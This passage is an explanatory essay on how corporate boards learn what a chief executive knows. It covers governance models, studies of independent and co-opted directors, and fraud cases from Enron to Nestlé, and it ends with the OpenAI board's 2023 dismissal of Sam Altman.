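Baldenius returned to the question with Xiaojing Meng and Lin Qiu in *Biased Boards*, where cheap talk between the chief executive and the board works perfectly up to a certain level of disagreement and conveys nothing beyond it. The board can do better by committing, before it asks for a report, to a menu of investments designed so that the chief executive will pick the one that matches what they know.

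Shareholders can also reduce the disagreement by paying the chief executive in shares, which weakens the urge to build an empire. *Biased Boards*, a 2024 summary by the model's authors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that shareholders who want the two sides to communicate typically choose a friendly board and a generous share package together. In this model, the combination makes sense for shareholders, especially when the chief executive starts out knowing much more than the board, although many earlier writers took it as a sign that executives were helping themselves at shareholders' expense.

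A friendly board helps most when the chief executive is honest but expects to be second-guessed. Such a chief executive might admit to a sympathetic board that a project is failing, and get help with it. The board could also learn of a danger that the chief executive has not recognised as one. Friendliness does little against a chief executive who is deliberately concealing a danger. They will not reveal it if the board would dismiss them over it, and a board so friendly that it would do nothing is useless as a safeguard even if they do reveal it. Paying in shares similarly does little to restrain someone who wants the technology for a purpose other than money, or whose dangerous plan would also be profitable.

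A board that is friendly to the chief executive may hear more about the company's strategy, but directors who give up independence for that information become less willing to overrule the chief executive. A board needs that willingness most when it faces a serious danger. Boards that want good advice may therefore need different directors from boards that want to catch a dangerous chief executive.

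### Two boards, or directors who dig

For ordinary business decisions, separating advice from monitoring might avoid the problem, because the chief executive can get advice without also informing the monitors. Adams and Ferreira compare single boards with two-tier systems such as Germany's, where a supervisory board oversees a separate management board. To catch a danger, however, the monitors would have to learn what the advisers know, and a chief executive who expects the advisers to pass it on will be as guarded with them as with a single board.

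In Baldenius, Melumad and Meng's model, the board can investigate for itself. Some directors are monitors, who try to uncover what the chief executive knows. Others are advisers, who look for useful facts that the chief executive does not have. Replacing advisers with monitors makes the board more likely to learn what the chief executive knows but less likely to discover anything new. If the monitors succeed, the board can veto a decision that does not fit the facts.

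The ideal share of monitors among directors rises, drops and then rises again as the chief executive's bias grows. While the bias is small, the board lets the chief executive decide, and the ideal share rises with the bias. Once the bias is large enough, the board does better to make the decision itself. Its own discoveries are then more valuable, so the ideal share drops. With still more bias, the share rises again because the chief executive's reports become so noisy that the board has to find out directly.

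In the paper's numerical example, the chief executive's private information ranges from 0 to 2, and the board takes over when the bias exceeds 0.17. When the bias exceeds 0.5, the chief executive's reports convey no information, and the best board has equal numbers of monitors and advisers. This result is more useful to a board worried about danger than advice to be friendlier, because it does not rely on the chief executive's goodwill.

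The chief executive can resist board control by choosing projects that are hard for outsiders to understand. The greater the chief executive's information advantage, the more willing the board is to leave the decision to the chief executive. When Baldenius and colleagues let the chief executive widen the range of private information from 2 to 3.5, the bias at which the board takes over could rise from 0.17 to 0.97. Shareholders can sometimes prevent this by appointing early on a board made up mostly of advisers, since such a board will want to make the decision itself.

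Some chief executives in the model want more monitors than shareholders do. A board full of monitors has few ideas of its own, so it is more willing to let the chief executive decide. These chief executives accept more scrutiny to keep control. A chief executive who welcomes auditors and compliance experts onto the board may therefore have selfish reasons. Baldenius and colleagues apply this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened the monitoring role of US boards. They conclude that when the chief executive chooses the directors, the act can benefit shareholders only if the chief executive's bias is small.

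Some of the model's assumptions favor boards. It assumes that shareholders know how biased the chief executive is when they choose the directors, but a dangerous chief executive hides that bias. It also assumes that the monitors' chance of success depends only on their number. The authors suggest that later work could make it depend on the project's complexity as well. If complexity also hampers the monitors, or if the chief executive can coach the people they question, adding monitors will help less than the model predicts.

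### When the supervisor joins in

A board may have someone else investigate, such as the head of internal audit, the unit that checks a company's controls and reports to both the board and management. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) deals with the risk that this person sides with the people they are checking. In the model, a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent. Sometimes the supervisor finds hard evidence about the agent, and sometimes there is nothing to find. The supervisor cannot invent evidence but can hide it and claim to have found none. The principal then faces Dye's problem with the supervisor as well, and the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to stay silent.

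To prevent such a deal, the principal has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's best offer. Suppose that burying an audit finding is worth $5 million to the chief executive, and that a secret favor is worth half as much to the auditor as it costs the chief executive. The board would have to make reporting the finding worth at least $2.5 million to the auditor. A chief executive who places a very high value on control could outbid most boards, and may not need to pay anything if they also decide the auditor's salary and next promotion.

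Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking before any evidence is found. They show that the principal can ignore this possibility when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Searching for a well-hidden danger is neither cheap nor likely to succeed, so this result doesn't apply to it. An auditor who has stopped looking can file the same clean report as one who searched hard and found nothing, so a board should ask which records the auditor examined and which tests they ran.

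Shareholders have the same worry about directors, who are also supervisors. Independence rules limit what a chief executive can offer a director, but they do not cover friendship, an introduction to another board or the director's wish to keep a comfortable board seat.

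## Do more independent boards learn more?

After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, US regulators tried to make boards tougher by putting more outsiders on them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required all audit committee members to be independent, and the stock exchanges then required a majority of directors to be independent. A more independent board might judge information more fairly but receive less of it.

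Researchers can seldom observe what directors know, so most have studied outcomes that depend partly on it, such as profits and the dismissal of failing chief executives. When a board keeps a bad chief executive, the outcome alone does not show whether the directors were unaware of the problem or knew and did nothing.

### A separate chair and more outsiders

Separating the jobs of chair and chief executive takes control of the board's agenda away from the person it is reviewing, but there is little evidence that this improves results. *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring* (Hambrick, Misangyi and Park, 2015) cites a 1998 meta-analysis that found no relationship between a company's performance and either a separate chair or an independent board. This is weak evidence about how much boards learn, because performance depends on many other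 things and companies choose their own arrangements. But a separate chair can still miss a lot, as Howard Schultz did at Starbucks.

An average of zero could also mean that outsiders help some companies and hurt others. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that adding outside directors improved performance where information about the company was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. They judged the difficulty by how many stock analysts followed the company, how wrong the analysts' forecasts were and how much the analysts disagreed.

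Duchin and colleagues' 2007 draft covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36% of them did not meet the upcoming board rules. Those companies had to change their boards and the rest did not, so a difference in later performance should come from the new directors rather than from a company's reasons for wanting them. The draft estimates the effect of raising the proportion of outside directors by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies. Earnings as a percentage of assets fell by 2.2 points where information about the company was hard to get and rose by 1.6 points where it was easy to get.

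Outsiders might also change how much a company discloses. *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2012) used the exchange rules to study 1,892 companies. After the rules forced companies to appoint more independent directors, investors were generally at less of an informational disadvantage, judging by the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares. Managers also published more frequent and more precise forecasts. Either the new directors demanded better information or managers offered it to attract them. However, the study measured what investors learned, and boards might learn more or less than investors do.

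Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, cast doubt on whether this research shows cause and effect. They re-examined Duchin and colleagues' study, one of three that seemed the strongest of their type. When they compared only companies that had been similar before the rules, having to comply no longer reliably predicted how much a board changed, and the method depends on that prediction. They found that the problem extends to other papers using the same rules, probably including Armstrong and colleagues'. Duchin and colleagues had replied to an early version of the criticism in a 2015 paper, which Atanasov and Black cite. Outsiders may still plausibly do worse when information is hard to get, as theory predicts, but the 2.2 and 1.6 point figures are not reliable predictions of what would happen to a company that added outsiders today.

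Independence rules can also change how directors spend their time. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* considers whether directors who spend more hours on fully independent committees have fewer opportunities to question managers. An audit committee without executives can discuss the chief executive freely, but it still relies on others to tell it what is happening in the company.

### Who else is on the board, and who arrived first

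*Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) compared companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies, from 2003 to 2014. It concluded that lone-insider boards, where the chief executive is the only insider, do not work as intended. Chief executives on these boards received roughly 81% more pay a year than their peers, according to *Excessive Pay* (Romanek, 2017). *Some Boards can be too Independent, Research Says*, in Chief Executive magazine, reports that companies with these boards were also 27% more likely to engage in financial misconduct and had 10% lower net income on average. If four in 100 companies with several insiders engaged in misconduct, about five in 100 with a lone insider would.

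A finance chief or head of operations on the board gives directors someone else to question, and a possible successor whom they know. Both make it easier to challenge the chief executive. But a powerful chief executive may keep colleagues off the board and also extract high pay, in which case that power would explain both the missing insiders and the pay. The misconduct figure is also weak because of how it was measured. Posner (2017), a lawyer who summarised the study, explains that the researchers counted material restatements, meaning serious corrections to published accounts, so a board that was better at catching false accounts could look worse. Posner adds that attention from analysts and large investors softened the effects on pay and performance but not on misconduct, which is much harder for outsiders to see than pay.

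Independent directors may also differ depending on who brought them in. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office, because the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them. In S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, co-opted directors made up 47% of the average board, and independent directors who had been there before the chief executive made up 35%. A board of ten with nine independent directors is 90% independent by the usual measure. If six of those nine joined under the current chief executive, only three members of the board are both independent and not co-opted.

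When co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, rose by one standard deviation, the link between poor performance and dismissal weakened by about two-thirds. If a bad year normally raised the risk of dismissal by three percentage points, the increase would be only one point at the more co-opted company. Chief executive pay and capital spending were also higher at companies with more co-opted boards. The overall share of independent directors explained little of this, but boards were stricter when more of their independent directors had joined before the chief executive took office.

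Coles and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between companies and checked that they were not just measuring how long chief executives had served. They also used the 2002 exchange rules, which led companies to appoint new independent directors and so made boards more co-opted. Atanasov and Black's criticism may apply to that test. Another limitation is that companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out.

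Directors could see the poor performance in this study, so the study mostly concerns their willingness to act. Armstrong and colleagues examined information more directly. They counted managers as more entrenched if company insiders owned a lot of shares or if many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. When the rules made boards more independent at companies with more entrenched managers, those managers issued fewer and vaguer forecasts. A chief executive who is secure enough can apparently respond to a more independent board by saying less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model.

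Later studies of co-opted boards suggest both harms and benefits. Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024), in *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, found that companies with more co-opted directors hold more cash, which they interpret as a sign that managers are serving themselves. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, because managers who worry less about losing their jobs can take more risks. An AI company might want an honest chief executive to have this job security, but the same security would protect a dangerous one equally well.

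### Independent directors who knew

Independent directors beat the market when they buy their own company's shares, which suggests that chief executives don't keep them uninformed. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, Ravina and Sapienza (2010) studied 527,999 trades at 10,654 companies that US executives and directors had to report from 1986 to 2003. Executives' purchases beat the market by an average of 12.1% over 180 trading days, or about nine months. Independent directors at the same companies did 2.1 percentage points worse, which still gave them more than four-fifths of the executives' advantage.

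The directors seem to have known about trouble as well. Neither group beat the market with its ordinary sales, which people often make to spread their savings. But independent directors did beat the market when they sold shares ahead of a large fall in the price or around the time the company corrected its accounts. Audit committee members earned an extra 1.9% on their purchases compared with other independent directors at the longest horizon, apparently because they learned something from committee work.

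This is strong evidence against the view that independent directors know next to nothing. Some of their success could come from buying after the price had dropped, as both they and the executives tended to do, but an earlier version of the study found that buying 20 trading days sooner would have earned much less. The results cover only directors who trade, which about half do in a given year. The executives in the comparison include people well below the chief executive, so the chief executive's own lead over the directors may be larger.

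The trades show that directors were informed, but directors could have learned all of this from the chief executive. The trades reveal only knowledge that moves the share price, which may not include a chief executive's hidden plans. Independent directors also knew least, relative to executives, at companies that gave shareholders the fewest rights and so the least power to step in. The gap disappeared at companies that gave shareholders the most rights.

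In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) studied how directors use their access to management. They read 4,758 pages of uncensored minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and include 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions or updates. Government ministers appoint these companies' directors, and the chief executive may not sit on the board, so the companies are a good place to see what boards do when the chief executive has no formal power over them.

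Boards asked for more information or a later update on 8% of the items, or roughly 200 requests in 402 meetings. They took some initiative on 8.1% of items, though the two groups may overlap. They voted against the chief executive, wholly or in part, only about 3% of the time (the paper gives both 2.5% and 3.3%), and management offered them more than one option on only 1% of items. Yet in 63% of meetings the board asked for more, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also report that larger boards asked for information more often but were less likely to vote unanimously.

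These boards were much more active than the ones Mace described, but most of that activity would not have shown up in a count of votes. Four chief executives left during the period, and the board had clearly pushed out at least two of them, though nobody could have known this from public information. Studies that rely on public data, including the one by Coles and colleagues, may therefore make boards look more passive than they are.

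Eleven state-linked companies are a small and unusual sample. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that the boards resemble those of listed companies in size and composition, and that their behaviour matches what directors elsewhere have described in interviews. But the chief executive attended virtually every meeting, and the minutes do not cover conversations outside the meetings. Directors also had to know enough about a subject to ask for more information on it, and a well-hidden danger would not have been on the agenda.

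Informed directors may also leave instead of speaking up. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Stulz describes research with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Angie Low on whether outside directors quit when the company needs them most. Resigning before bad news comes out spares these directors work and protects their reputations. If a director realizes something is wrong and resigns politely, the rest of the board may learn nothing from the resignation.

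### Four qualities in one person

Hambrick and colleagues think researchers have been wrong to focus on independence alone. They argue that a director needs four qualities to monitor well: independence, expertise in the subject at hand, enough time and the motivation to do unpleasant work. Each is of limited use without the others. An independent director who cannot follow the subject does not know what to ask, and an expert with a demanding job elsewhere may keep quiet because a good question could lead to more committee meetings. This would explain why independence alone predicts so little. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study in which independent directors held 71% of board seats at companies that committed fraud and 75% at similar companies that did not, a difference of less than half a seat on a board of ten.

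Board averages can hide the absence of any director with all four qualities. Suppose half of all outside directors have each quality, independently of the others. Only one director in 16 then has all four, and a board with nine outside directors has a 56% chance of having no such director. The board would still look respectable, with four or five experts and four or five people who have time to spare.

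Hambrick and colleagues expect one fully qualified director to make a difference and two to make a much larger one. A board can dismiss a lone objector as eccentric, but in experiments on problems with a correct answer, groups usually accepted that answer once two members supported it. A second voice would also help break the silence that Westphal and Bednar found. Hambrick and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test, and they assume that most chief executives mean well. They concede that even a highly qualified director may not achieve much alone if the chief executive is malevolent.

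### Outside directors at an AI company

These studies used data from before today's AI companies existed, so applying them to those companies takes some guesswork. Directors of an AI company probably find it very hard to get the information they need. Duchin and colleagues measured this difficulty using analysts' forecasts, which would not capture how hard it is to judge whether a model is safe and what the chief executive intends to do with it, the main problem for these directors. If outsiders do worse when information is hard to get, an AI company that fills its board with distinguished generalists may get little oversight from them. Such directors could delay harmless projects and approve dangerous ones. But the usual alternative, more insiders, would mean relying on people whose careers depend on the chief executive.

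Independent experts are also hard to find when most of the experts work in the industry. Accounting is easier, because a board can recruit a retired partner from an audit firm. If only one outside director in ten had the expertise, and the other three qualities were still as common as in the earlier example, there would be an 89% chance that none of a board's nine outside directors had all four qualities.

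Hambrick and colleagues suggest motivating directors by having them buy shares with their own money. These directors would lose money from fraud or a foolish acquisition, so they should watch for both. The incentive may work badly when the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. For example, a director with a large personal stake has a reason not to press a safety concern that could delay a profitable model.

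Co-option is little help in comparing AI companies whose founders still run them. Nearly every director joined after the founder took charge, so almost all of these boards would score close to the maximum. It would be more useful to know who chose each director and who can remove them, particularly where the founder controls the shareholder vote. But even in the Israeli companies, where outsiders appointed the board, directors depended on management for most of what they discussed.

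An AI company with one board seat to fill might therefore do better with a retired safety researcher who can work two days a week than with another former chief executive. The researcher would know which test results to ask for and could tell when an answer was evasive. Management would still control which results were available to the board, unless the board could also get them directly.

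## How have boards found out that a chief executive misled them?

Boards have usually found out because someone outside the boardroom forced them to look into it. In six well-documented cases, from Enron in 2001 to Nestlé in 2025, the pressure came from newspapers, a city's lawyers or anonymous staff. At Enron and Wells Fargo, executives just below the chief executive did much of the misleading, but the directors depended on management's account, as in the other cases.

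### Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Two years earlier, its board had let the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. Management assured the directors that senior executives reviewed every deal. Fastow told the board's finance committee that he spent about three hours a week on the partnerships, and several directors understood that his pay from them was modest.

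*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry commissioned by Enron's own board, found that Fastow had in fact made at least $30 million. One investment of $25,000 brought him $4.5 million in about two months. Enron also used deals with the partnerships to hide losses, and so overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. The executives who were supposed to review the deals barely did so, and the approval forms came with the boxes already ticked.

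Several people knew enough about Fastow's conflict of interest to worry. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, went to Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, in March 2000. In his notes, McMahon complained about having to negotiate against Fastow, his own boss. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's pay, and neither man told the board. In February 2001, 14 partners at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, discussed the conflict and whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it, but when the firm briefed the board's audit committee a week later, it apparently did not mention the partners' reservations.

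In October 2001, Enron announced a large loss on its dealings with LJM2, and newspapers wrote about Fastow's role. The board did not ask Fastow how much the partnerships had paid him until then, more than two years after it approved the first one.

Mitchell counted Enron among the scandals in which executives had kept the board ignorant, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) that much of what was wrong "was not concealed" from the directors. In February 1999, Andersen gave the audit committee a sheet that rated every accounting issue on it as high risk in at least one respect. The lead auditor wrote in handwritten notes for that meeting that many of Enron's practices "push limits", and a colleague confirmed through a lawyer that the committee had heard this. The committee's chairman did not remember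 it, and recalled that the auditors usually expressed comfort, even when management was out of the room.

All 13 directors the subcommittee interviewed denied that the board had failed in its duties. Powers and colleagues mostly blamed management but thought that a more vigilant board could have prevented the abuses or caught them earlier. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the directors knew about the arrangement and its risks but not how much money Fastow was taking from it. They could have found out by asking for his tax return from the partnerships, though some witnesses thought that asking would have been intrusive.

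### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, set sales targets so high that some branch staff opened accounts customers had not asked for. In May 2015, two weeks after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued over these practices, managers told the board's risk committee that an investigation had led to 230 dismissals and that the bank's controls were working. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the independent directors commissioned from an outside law firm, shows that the retail division lost 1,229 employees over sales practices in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, through dismissal or resignation. Together, that is about eleven times the number managers gave the committee.

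The head of internal investigations had the full figures. The chief executive, John Stumpf, read a draft of the presentation and asked the staff to add the number of dismissals. The next draft disclosed that about 1% of employees in the regional bank had lost their jobs this way, but the figure was removed during a conference call. Everyone on the call whom the lawyers interviewed said they could not remember why. Judging by the emails, the retail division's risk officer probably argued that the figure was unreliable, and the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, supported him. Tolstedt declined an interview.

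Stumpf had long played the problem down, but this time he asked for the right number and the board still did not get it. The board would have been wrong to blame him for the missing figure.

The directors first paid attention to the issue after the Los Angeles Times wrote about it in December 2013. Managers rated it a high risk in 2014, then lowered it to medium in February 2015, three months before the lawsuit. The risk committee forcefully criticized the May presentation as unconvincing, but it took another year for a board committee to receive accurate totals for 2014 and 2015. The directors learned the full count, about 5,300 dismissals since 2011, from the bank's settlements with the city and federal regulators in September 2016.

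### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard reported holding €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its balance sheet, but the money did not exist. Pav Gill, a lawyer in the company's Singapore office, had gathered evidence of forged contracts in 2018, and the Financial Times began publishing stories based on such evidence in January 2019. Wirecard denied the stories, and Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against the journalists.

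Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit in October 2019, after more documents leaked. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether a large part of the company's revenue was real. In June, two Philippine banks said the documents supposedly proving that they held Wirecard's money were not genuine. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts, and the company filed for insolvency a week later. The chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denied the charges, saying he was also a victim of the fraud.

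### Nestlé, BP and McDonald's

Three more boards had to find out about their chief executive's relationships with staff. The conduct was much less serious than the fraud at Wirecard, but each chief executive gave the board a false or incomplete answer to a direct question.

In May 2025 someone used Nestlé's internal hotline to allege that Laurent Freixe, the chief executive, was having a relationship with an employee and favouring that person. DairyReporter's *Nestlé’s CFO Anna Manz* (2025) quotes the finance chief's account of what followed. An internal investigation overseen by the board found no evidence, and Freixe denied the relationship in a personal statement. More complaints arrived with slightly different information, so the board ordered a broader, external investigation, and dismissed Freixe on September 1. In a Financial Times article that Swissinfo republished as *The meltdown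 at Nestlé*, Nestlé executives said the relationship had been an "open secret" among management.

BP's board received an anonymous allegation about the chief executive, Bernard Looney, in May 2022. Looney disclosed a few past relationships with colleagues, and the board, with help from outside lawyers, found no breach of the company's code. After further allegations, Looney admitted in September 2023 that his earlier disclosures had been incomplete, and resigned.

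McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. Easterbrook told the company's investigators that there had been no others, and a search of his phone found nothing to contradict him, so he left with a large severance package. In July 2020 the company received an anonymous tip about another relationship. It then searched its own email servers and found sexually explicit pictures of employees that Easterbrook had forwarded to a personal account and deleted from his phone. McDonald's sued, and Easterbrook returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

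| Company | Early warning to the board | What settled the matter | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Newspaper article, December 2013 | Legal settlements, September 2016 | About 33 months |
| Enron | Auditors' high-risk ratings, February 1999 | Announced loss and press reports, October 2001 | About 32 months |
| Wirecard | Newspaper article, January 2019 | Banks disowned documents, June 2020 | About 17 months |
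| BP | Anonymous allegation, May 2022 | Further allegations and an admission, September 2023 | About 16 months |
| McDonald's | Allegation of one relationship, October 2019 | Search of email servers, July 2020 | About nine months |
| Nestlé | Hotline complaint, May 2025 | Second investigation, September 2025 | Under four months |

The three cases about money took the longest to uncover, probably because an affair is a single fact that many colleagues can see, while false accounts have to be checked deal by deal. Nestlé's board might have taken much longer to find out if its employees had given up after the first complaint.

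### Why the first inquiry found nothing

Enron had a chance to investigate before the news broke. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, wrote to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals." Lay found the letter alarming, and he and Enron's general counsel asked Vinson & Elkins, the company's longstanding law firm, to investigate. The firm had worked on some of the deals Watkins complained about, and she pointed this out to Lay.

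Enron and the law firm agreed that the lawyers would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail. The lawyers got most of their documents from the legal department of Fastow's group. Apart from Watkins, they interviewed only senior people at Enron and Andersen, most of whom had a stake in the outcome. On October 15, the day before Enron announced its loss, they reported that the facts did not justify a wider investigation by independent lawyers or auditors. Powers and colleagues judged that the review's scope and method had "largely predetermined" its result. They said they had found the worst problems only by questioning the accounting advice and examining deals in detail, the two steps the lawyers had agreed to skip.

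Nestlé's first inquiry was internal, and a chief executive controls the careers of the staff who carry out such an inquiry. The board may not have wanted to find anything either. Goswami (2025), in *Nestlé’s CFO acknowledges board waited to launch deeper CEO probe*, points out that the chairman, Paul Bulcke, had played a large part in choosing Freixe less than a year earlier. The share price had risen 30% from its low, and another dismissal would give the company its third chief executive in three years. The motive is a journalist's inference, but any board that has recently appointed a chief executive will feel some of the same reluctance.

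Hiring outsiders does not solve the problem on its own. BP and McDonald's both used outside lawyers in their first inquiries, but BP's board had little evidence beyond an anonymous allegation and Looney's own disclosures, and the investigators at McDonald's searched a phone from which Easterbrook could delete things. At Nestlé, Bulcke helped oversee the inquiry that led to Freixe's dismissal, according to Dairy Industries International's *Nestlé board appoints Philipp Navratil as CEO as Freixe dismissed* (2025). An inquiry's scope and access to records seem to matter at least as much as who runs it.

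The figure of 230 dismissals at Wells Fargo also came from a narrow search. The division had looked for employees who changed customers' phone numbers, usually to stop the bank's quality surveys from reaching them, and counted an employee as a suspect only after 50 changes in three months. The risk committee's chairman challenged that threshold at the meeting, but he did not know that another department had a count ten times as high.

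The fuller inquiries that came later deserve more trust for what they found in documents than for how they divided the blame, because directors commissioned them and were also among their subjects. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the bank's report only nominally independent. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, opposed the re-election of all four directors who had overseen the report. Herbert Winokur, one of the three members of the Enron inquiry, had chaired the board's finance committee during the events under investigation, and he left the conclusions about the board to the other two.

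### Records that somebody else kept

Original records settled most of these cases. McDonald's found the pictures on its servers. At Wirecard, the banks themselves said that the documents the company had been relying on were false. Emails and successive drafts show what happened to Wells Fargo's missing figure, though no witness could remember it. Senate investigators could compare the Enron directors' memories with the auditor's handwritten notes.

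Most of these records had existed for months or years before anybody asked for them. At Wells Fargo, consultants with unrestricted access to the bank's databases calculated the share of new checking and savings accounts that ever received a meaningful deposit. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales targets became harder to meet. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the sales culture, and a board that received it every quarter would have had a reason to ask questions well before the first newspaper article.

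The records were useful because the people they incriminated did not control them. Easterbrook could delete material from his phone, but not from the company's server. Tolstedt's division could have a figure removed from a presentation, but it could not alter the investigators' files. A second inquiry would find much less if the chief executive could change the underlying records or decide how long the company keeps them.

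### Who exposes fraud

Larger studies also suggest that boards and auditors seldom uncover a deception. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13% and industry regulators 13%. Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, 7%.

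Employees know the most but have good reason to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowing employees the study could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. Money seems to make employees more willing to speak up. In health care, where the government is a major customer and the law gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

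A board investigating false accounts has to consider that the people who normally explain the accounts may have taken part. In 2010, COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, published a study of 347 cases of fraudulent reporting that the SEC pursued between 1998 and 2007. The SEC named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89% of them. The share among all frauds could be lower, because the SEC may prefer cases against senior people.

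An earlier COSO study of 200 cases, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations summarises, found that companies with fraudulent accounts tended to have boards "dominated by insiders" and weak audit committees that rarely met. In the 2010 study, however, the boards of fraudulent companies were much like those of similar honest companies in size, independence and number of meetings. Companies may have learned to make their boards look respectable, which would make these features less useful for detecting fraud.

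### The deceptions nobody found

All of this evidence comes from deceptions that were discovered. Any chief executives in these studies who misled their boards without being caught are counted as honest.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its other clients had to find new auditors and faced closer scrutiny from investors and regulators. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun earlier came to light at these companies and at others. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, the difference shows how much fraud normally stays hidden. The paper estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light, and that around 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The extra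 scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so the hidden share may be larger.

The known cases also cannot show how reliable any warning sign is. Andersen put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000, but the value of that rating as a warning depends on how many honest clients received it too. Similarly, some first inquiries find nothing because the allegation is false, and those inquiries rarely make the news.

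Whether a deception comes out may depend partly on whether the board is already unhappy. Goswami cites a count of at least 14 chief executives dismissed since 2016 over apparently consensual affairs, often when the company was also in trouble. BP's shareholders were restless before Looney left. Ann Lipton, a corporate governance scholar whom Goswami quotes, assumes that some of these boards had other reasons for acting. If so, boards question chief executives with excellent results more gently, and the known cases underrepresent those executives.

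Nearly all of these cases concern money or personal conduct, and none involves a chief executive trying to seize power, so they are of limited use to a board worried about a dangerous chief executive. False accounts have to be continually maintained, and the deception tends to fail when the business does badly, as Enron's did when its share price fell. At least one other person knows about an affair, and often many colleagues do too. But someone who intends to misuse a company's technology later may not need to falsify anything today. The plan might still require help from many employees, any of whom could reveal it, though perhaps too late.

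## What did OpenAI's board know about Sam Altman in 2023, and from whom?

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation. Three of its six members worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On November 16, Sutskever and the outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman. Altman returned within a week, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four signatories who kept a board seat.

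The best evidence about what these directors knew comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath and faced questions from both sides, so their accounts deserve more weight than interviews or leaks. But they were recalling events from years earlier, and several had a stake in how those events were portrayed. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now run competing AI companies. Sutskever also still has a financial interest in OpenAI and thinks the company is probably paying his legal fees. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

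### What the directors say they were not told

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, also a director at the time, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about hearing nothing beforehand.

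Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered this complaint in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Staff apparently expected little from it. The Atlantic reported that some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Perhaps nobody thought the launch was worth mentioning to the board. Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew about it, so they could have told the others too. Even on this innocent account, the outside directors heard about a launch only if executives expected it to matter, and executives greatly underestimated this one.

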